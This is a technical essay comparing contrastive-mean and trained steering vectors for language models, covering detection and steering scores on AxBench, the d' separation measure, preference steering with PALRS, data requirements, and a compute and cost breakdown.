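Training alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. The vector in the last row was also trained with gradient descent, but it scored far below the contrastive mean, probably because its factor stayed at 1 during training. ReFT-r1 may avoid this problem because its training strength depends on the size of the hidden states.

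The score of 0.630 on the 9B model may understate how well ReFT-r1 can steer. To save compute, Wu and colleagues chose its learning rate, batch size and number of epochs by how well it detected concepts, then used the same settings for steering.

The contrastive mean has a handicap too, because of the data. Texts with the concept respond to instructions in the concept's own genre (ordinary text, code or mathematics). The texts without it are shared between all concepts, and 70% of them respond to ordinary text instructions. For a concept such as "C++ syntax", the difference between the means therefore points partly toward code in general. That part does little to reduce the loss in cross-entropy training, because a model responding to a coding instruction already assigns a high probability to code. About a quarter of the concepts are coding concepts, so this could noticeably lower the contrastive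 mean's average score. Computing the contrastive mean from matched pairs, with and without the concept, would be a fairer test of subtraction.

### Detection and steering

In the detection test, each method scores about 72 new texts per concept by how strongly they express the concept. Some texts are deliberately difficult because they use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

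The contrastive mean has the highest average score for detecting concepts, 0.942, but its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 isn't statistically significant. It steers less than half as well as ReFT-r1.

The linear probe, a classifier trained to recognize tokens from texts with the concept, shows most clearly that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly. It ties for first place in detection, but its steering score is only about a third to two thirds of the contrastive mean's. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break hidden states down into thousands of learned directions. When they used labelled examples to choose the SAE direction that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

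A likely reason is that the hidden state at the word "bridge" reflects a word the model has just read, while making the model write "bridge" requires changing the hidden state before the word appears. Averages over all the tokens in a text mix information about the word just read with information that affects the next word, and detection can rely on the first kind alone. Counting words, without using the language model, scored 0.914, so most of the detection task can be solved by recognizing vocabulary.

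Someone who wants to monitor a model therefore has little reason to use a trained method, because the contrastive mean is sufficient and requires only forward passes.

### Behaviours that contrastive means can steer

Contrastive means have a better record on behaviours where the model already has two plausible options, such as agreeing with the user or disagreeing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines 36 datasets of this kind and finds that one number predicts fairly well whether contrastive steering will work. The method projects the hidden states of both sets onto the line through their means and computes

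$$d' = \frac{m^+ - m^-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the projected means and $s_+$ and $s_-$ the standard deviations. If the means are 3 apart and both standard deviations are 1, $d'$ is 3 and the two sets barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 3, $d'$ is 1, and a shift that suits one example will be wrong for many others. Datasets with a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer examples in which the vector pushed the model the wrong way.

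This is consistent with the detection results from AxBench. Good separation makes contrastive steering more likely to succeed on behaviours like these, but it doesn't ensure that the vector can insert an unrelated subject.

Sharma and Trivedi compared contrastive means and trained vectors directly. They used 50 examples for each of seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, and measured how often the model preferred the desired one of two answers. These are averages over the seven, in percent, for training on pairs of answers:

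| Model | No steering | Contrastive mean | Trained vector | COLD-FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 62 | 72 | 69 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55 | 53 | 54 | 61 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 | 53 | 57 | 93 |

The contrastive mean is more accurate on one model and the trained vector on two, by 1 to 4 points. The published accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test questions per behaviour, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

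The trained vector had very little training, however. Two epochs of 50 examples in batches of eight make only 14 updates. At a learning rate of 0.001, each coordinate could move by about 0.014, and the whole vector by a length of less than 1. In free-text generation, the judged power-seeking of Llama-2-7B-chat stayed at 2.00 out of 5 with the trained vector, the same as without steering, and rose to 2.22 with the contrastive mean. Cao and colleagues had clearly shifted the same trait in the same model, with far more examples. Sharma and Trivedi also edited only the first generated token in this test, which weakens the effect of any vector. Their results support using contrastive means when there is time for only a few updates, but they don't show what a fully trained vector would have achieved.

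The last column suggests that both vectors left a lot of useful information in the examples unused. COLD-FD is Sharma and Trivedi's own method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, moves the weights slightly along it, and measures how the hidden states of the current prompt shift. It then adds an enlarged version of that shift. This takes one backward pass per example, with no repeated updates. However, every new prompt needs two forward passes, and the method has to store a gradient as large as the weights it covers.

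### Preference steering without training

The most ambitious claim for contrastive means comes from La Cava and Tagarelli (2025). In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, they use them to improve mathematics and programming, tasks for which engineers would normally fine-tune. They call the method PALRS, and it works as follows:

1. Take 100 preference pairs. Run the model on each response alone, without the question, and record the hidden states at the template tokens that come after the text.
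2. Subtract the mean for rejected responses from the mean for preferred ones, at each of these token positions and in each of the middle and later layers.
3. Keep the difference with the largest component along the mean for preferred responses, and rescale it to that mean's length.
4. Add it to every token in its layer, multiplied by a steering factor.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with GSM8K for arithmetic and HumanEval for programming. Each task has its own vector.

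| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, steered | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 | 41 | 38 | 48 |
| Llama 3B | 62 | 70 | 60 | 67 |
| Llama 8B | 72 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 53 | 15 | 23 |
| OLMo 7B | 75 | 77 | 52 | 60 |

Accuracy on five unrelated benchmarks stayed about the same for most models, though Llama 3B lost around 3% on average with the arithmetic vector. AxBench vectors badly damaged arithmetic, so a vector that improves it without harming much else is impressive.

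The size of the improvement is uncertain because La Cava and Tagarelli report the best settings for each model. They searched over steering factors and subsets of the data, and the highest of several noisy scores will tend to beat the baseline even if the vector does nothing. They treat gains above 2% as significant because their shortened benchmarks estimate the full benchmarks to within about 2% on average, but that margin doesn't account for picking the best of many runs. Selection alone probably can't explain a gain of 10 points on GSM8K, but it might explain a gain of 2. The best steering factor also varied by model. Some models got worse above 0.4, while others improved up to 0.8, and a factor of 1 oversteered every model.

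PALRS also matched or beat models whose weights the researchers had trained with DPO or SimPO. For Llama 8B, finding the vector took about 25 seconds and DPO took 2,444 seconds, about 98 times as long. But the DPO result is the best from runs with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pairs, so part of the difference may come from DPO training on more data. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, an optimized vector trained on the same 100 pairs as PALRS.

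La Cava and Tagarelli justify the subtraction with Nora Belrose's (2023) result that no linear method has a lower worst-case error in recovering a linearly encoded concept. This is a good argument for using contrastive means to estimate how a model represents a concept, but it doesn't cover how later layers will respond when someone adds the vector.

Song, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* that adapting a model to a user's favourite topics or writing style requires only a "rough" direction, so fine-tuning is more than the task needs. Their vectors, built without optimization, steered models of up to 9 billion parameters toward topics and styles better than ordinary contrastive means did.

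They also prove that a good steering direction brings the output close to what the user wants. The proof assumes that the model treats the added vector as information about the user's preferences and conditions its output on it. But this assumption is in doubt, and it would fail in the bridge example.

### Does AxBench favour training?

Sharma and Trivedi leave AxBench out of their tests, describing its task as one of ignoring the instructions. That isn't accurate, because a response unrelated to the instruction scores zero. Still, the benchmark rewards some odd responses. The template for the prompting baseline includes a request for references to the concept even if it "seems out of context". The template for the training responses includes a request for a connection to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". The judge rates instruction-following only by topic,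 so a response can get full marks without being informative.

This favours trained vectors over contrastive means in two ways. First, the training responses demonstrate the unusual behaviour that the test rewards, and cross-entropy puts the most weight on the tokens that make them unusual. Second, the model almost never shows this behaviour by itself. A moderate edit can switch a model from one plausible answer to another, but making it discuss natural selection in terms of picnics takes a much stronger edit, which also amplifies any irrelevant component of the vector.

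AxBench is a good guide for inserting unrelated subjects into a model's output, but a poor one for making a model refuse more often. It may also underrate directions that weren't trained for steering, even at inserting subjects. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels of SAE directions with a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling them. The directions then came close to LoRA on AxBench. In the original comparison, LoRA had scored around 0.6 and SAEs below 0.2. SAE training reconstructs hidden states and doesn't optimize the output for any particular concept, but some of the resulting directions evidently steer well, and the difficulty is identifying them.

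### How many examples each method needs

A contrastive mean needs enough examples for irrelevant differences to average out. Suppose the average hidden state of a single text typically lies a distance $D$ from the mean of its group. With $n$ independent texts in each group, chance differences between the groups add an error of length about

$$D\sqrt{2/n}.$$

For $D = 100$, the noise has a length of 17 with 72 texts per group and 82 with three. A true difference of length 30 would be clear with 72 texts but lost in the noise with three. Adding more texts helps more than using longer ones, because the tokens of one text share its subject and style. Matched pairs help a lot, because whatever the two responses share cancels in the subtraction.

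More data can't remove a systematic difference such as authorship, however. In the bridge example, a million texts would still give (4, 1).

The texts without the property don't have to be collected specially. A common shortcut, described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset. If a fraction $p$ of the dataset has the property, the result is

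$$\mu^+ - \big(p\,\mu^+ + (1-p)\,\mu^-\big) = (1-p)(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

which has the same direction as the ordinary contrastive mean and is only slightly shorter when $p$ is small.

Sharma and Trivedi write that methods such as ReFT require hundreds of training examples, but Wu and colleagues found that far fewer can be enough for ReFT-r1. They trained it on 6 to 144 examples for ten concepts, with three random seeds. At the earlier layers, scores rose with more data and then levelled off. They didn't vary the data for the contrastive mean in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better with very few examples.

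With few examples, an optimized vector can also overfit. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector has 2,304 trainable numbers. Seventy-two responses of about 100 tokens each contain roughly 7,000 tokens to predict, or about three per number. A single response provides only one token for every 23 numbers, so many different vectors could fit it perfectly. Subramani and colleagues deliberately overfitted a single vector to make GPT-2 repeat a whole sentence. For ReFT-r1, the search over 3, 6, 12 and 24 epochs selected 3 on both models. Longer training may have overfitted, though the selection was based on detection.

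Vectors trained on one example sometimes work on others. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) tests this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. The method optimizes a vector on a single example and adds it to the hidden states of all image tokens. The paper reports consistent improvements on inputs not used in the optimization. But the method picks its example from a large training set, using a criterion based on variance, so someone who starts with only one example might not do as well.

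The vector that MELBO found on one arithmetic problem is another case of such transfer. In both cases, the useful change was probably something general that the model could already do, like reasoning in steps or relying more on the image. One example can be enough to find a direction for that, but it can't show which of its features matter, so a vector for something specific, like a particular tutor's style, would need more examples.

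### The arithmetic of a whole job

The example model has 9 billion weights and 42 layers, and is edited after layer 20. The data are 72 pairs of responses with 150 tokens each, and training lasts 10 epochs.

The contrastive mean reads all 144 responses once and can stop at layer 20:

$$144 \times 150 \times 2 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times \tfrac{20}{42} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}.$$

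Cross-entropy training reads only the 72 target responses, but it does so ten times. Each pass goes forward through the whole model and back to layer 20:

$$72 \times 150 \times 10 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times \big(4 - \tfrac{40}{42}\big) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{15} \text{ operations}.$$

Training therefore takes 16 times as much arithmetic. It processes half as many responses, ten times over, at 3.2 times the cost per token.

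The ratio of 16 depends heavily on the loss and the number of epochs. It falls to about 5 with 3 epochs, as for ReFT-r1, and would rise to 66 with 10 epochs of RePS. Saving the hidden states below the edit lowers it from 16 to about 12. Sharma and Trivedi trained for two epochs, and their vector took only 2.1 times as long as the contrastive mean overall, or 2.9 times after subtracting the time for the unsteered model.

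Contrastive means have a larger advantage when nobody knows which layer to edit. One full forward pass over the data takes about $3.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations and gives the mean at every layer. Training a separate vector at each of the 42 layers would take about 310 times as many. Both sets of vectors would still need testing.

Both jobs are small in absolute terms. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take 1.5 seconds to compute the mean and 24 seconds to complete the training run. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the difference in cost is a little over one cent.

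### Data, judging and search

The other steps can cost more than either calculation. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating a concept's 144 training examples at about 0.8 cents. Preference training needs some extra responses because the original AxBench examples aren't paired. Choosing a steering factor takes 70 steered responses and 210 ratings. The judge, GPT-4o mini, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens at the time. If each rating takes 350 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the 210 ratings cost 2.4 cents. Based on Wu and colleagues' timings, generating the 70 responses takes up to two and a half minutes of GPU time.

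| Step, in cents per vector | Contrastive mean | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the examples | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Computing the vector | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Generating responses to choose the factor | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Judging them | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 11.6 | 12.8 |

The ratio falls from 16 to 1.1. The 24-second estimate is for training that uses the GPU efficiently, which small batches often don't do. If training took five minutes, the trained vector would cost about 28 cents, or 2.4 times as much as the contrastive mean.

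Training can cost less than using a contrastive mean. The joint training that Bao and colleagues propose eliminates the third and fourth steps, and the vector costs around 2 cents. A contrastive mean still needs those steps because its strength hasn't been tested.

The table leaves out the cost of searching for training settings. A contrastive mean doesn't need this search because it has no learning rate, batch size or number of epochs. Testing 24 combinations of settings at one layer, with three concepts each, means training and scoring 72 vectors, which costs about $8.60 at 12 cents each, not counting the examples. Spread over 500 vectors, the search adds less than 2 cents to each, a small cost for doubling the AxBench score. But for someone who needs a single vector, the search makes training about 75 times as expensive as the contrastive mean.

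When only one vector is needed, it therefore makes sense to compute the contrastive mean first. The same forward passes also give $d'$, which helps predict whether the vector will work before the model generates any steered text. If the steered responses are poor at every reasonable strength, the same examples can be reused for training.
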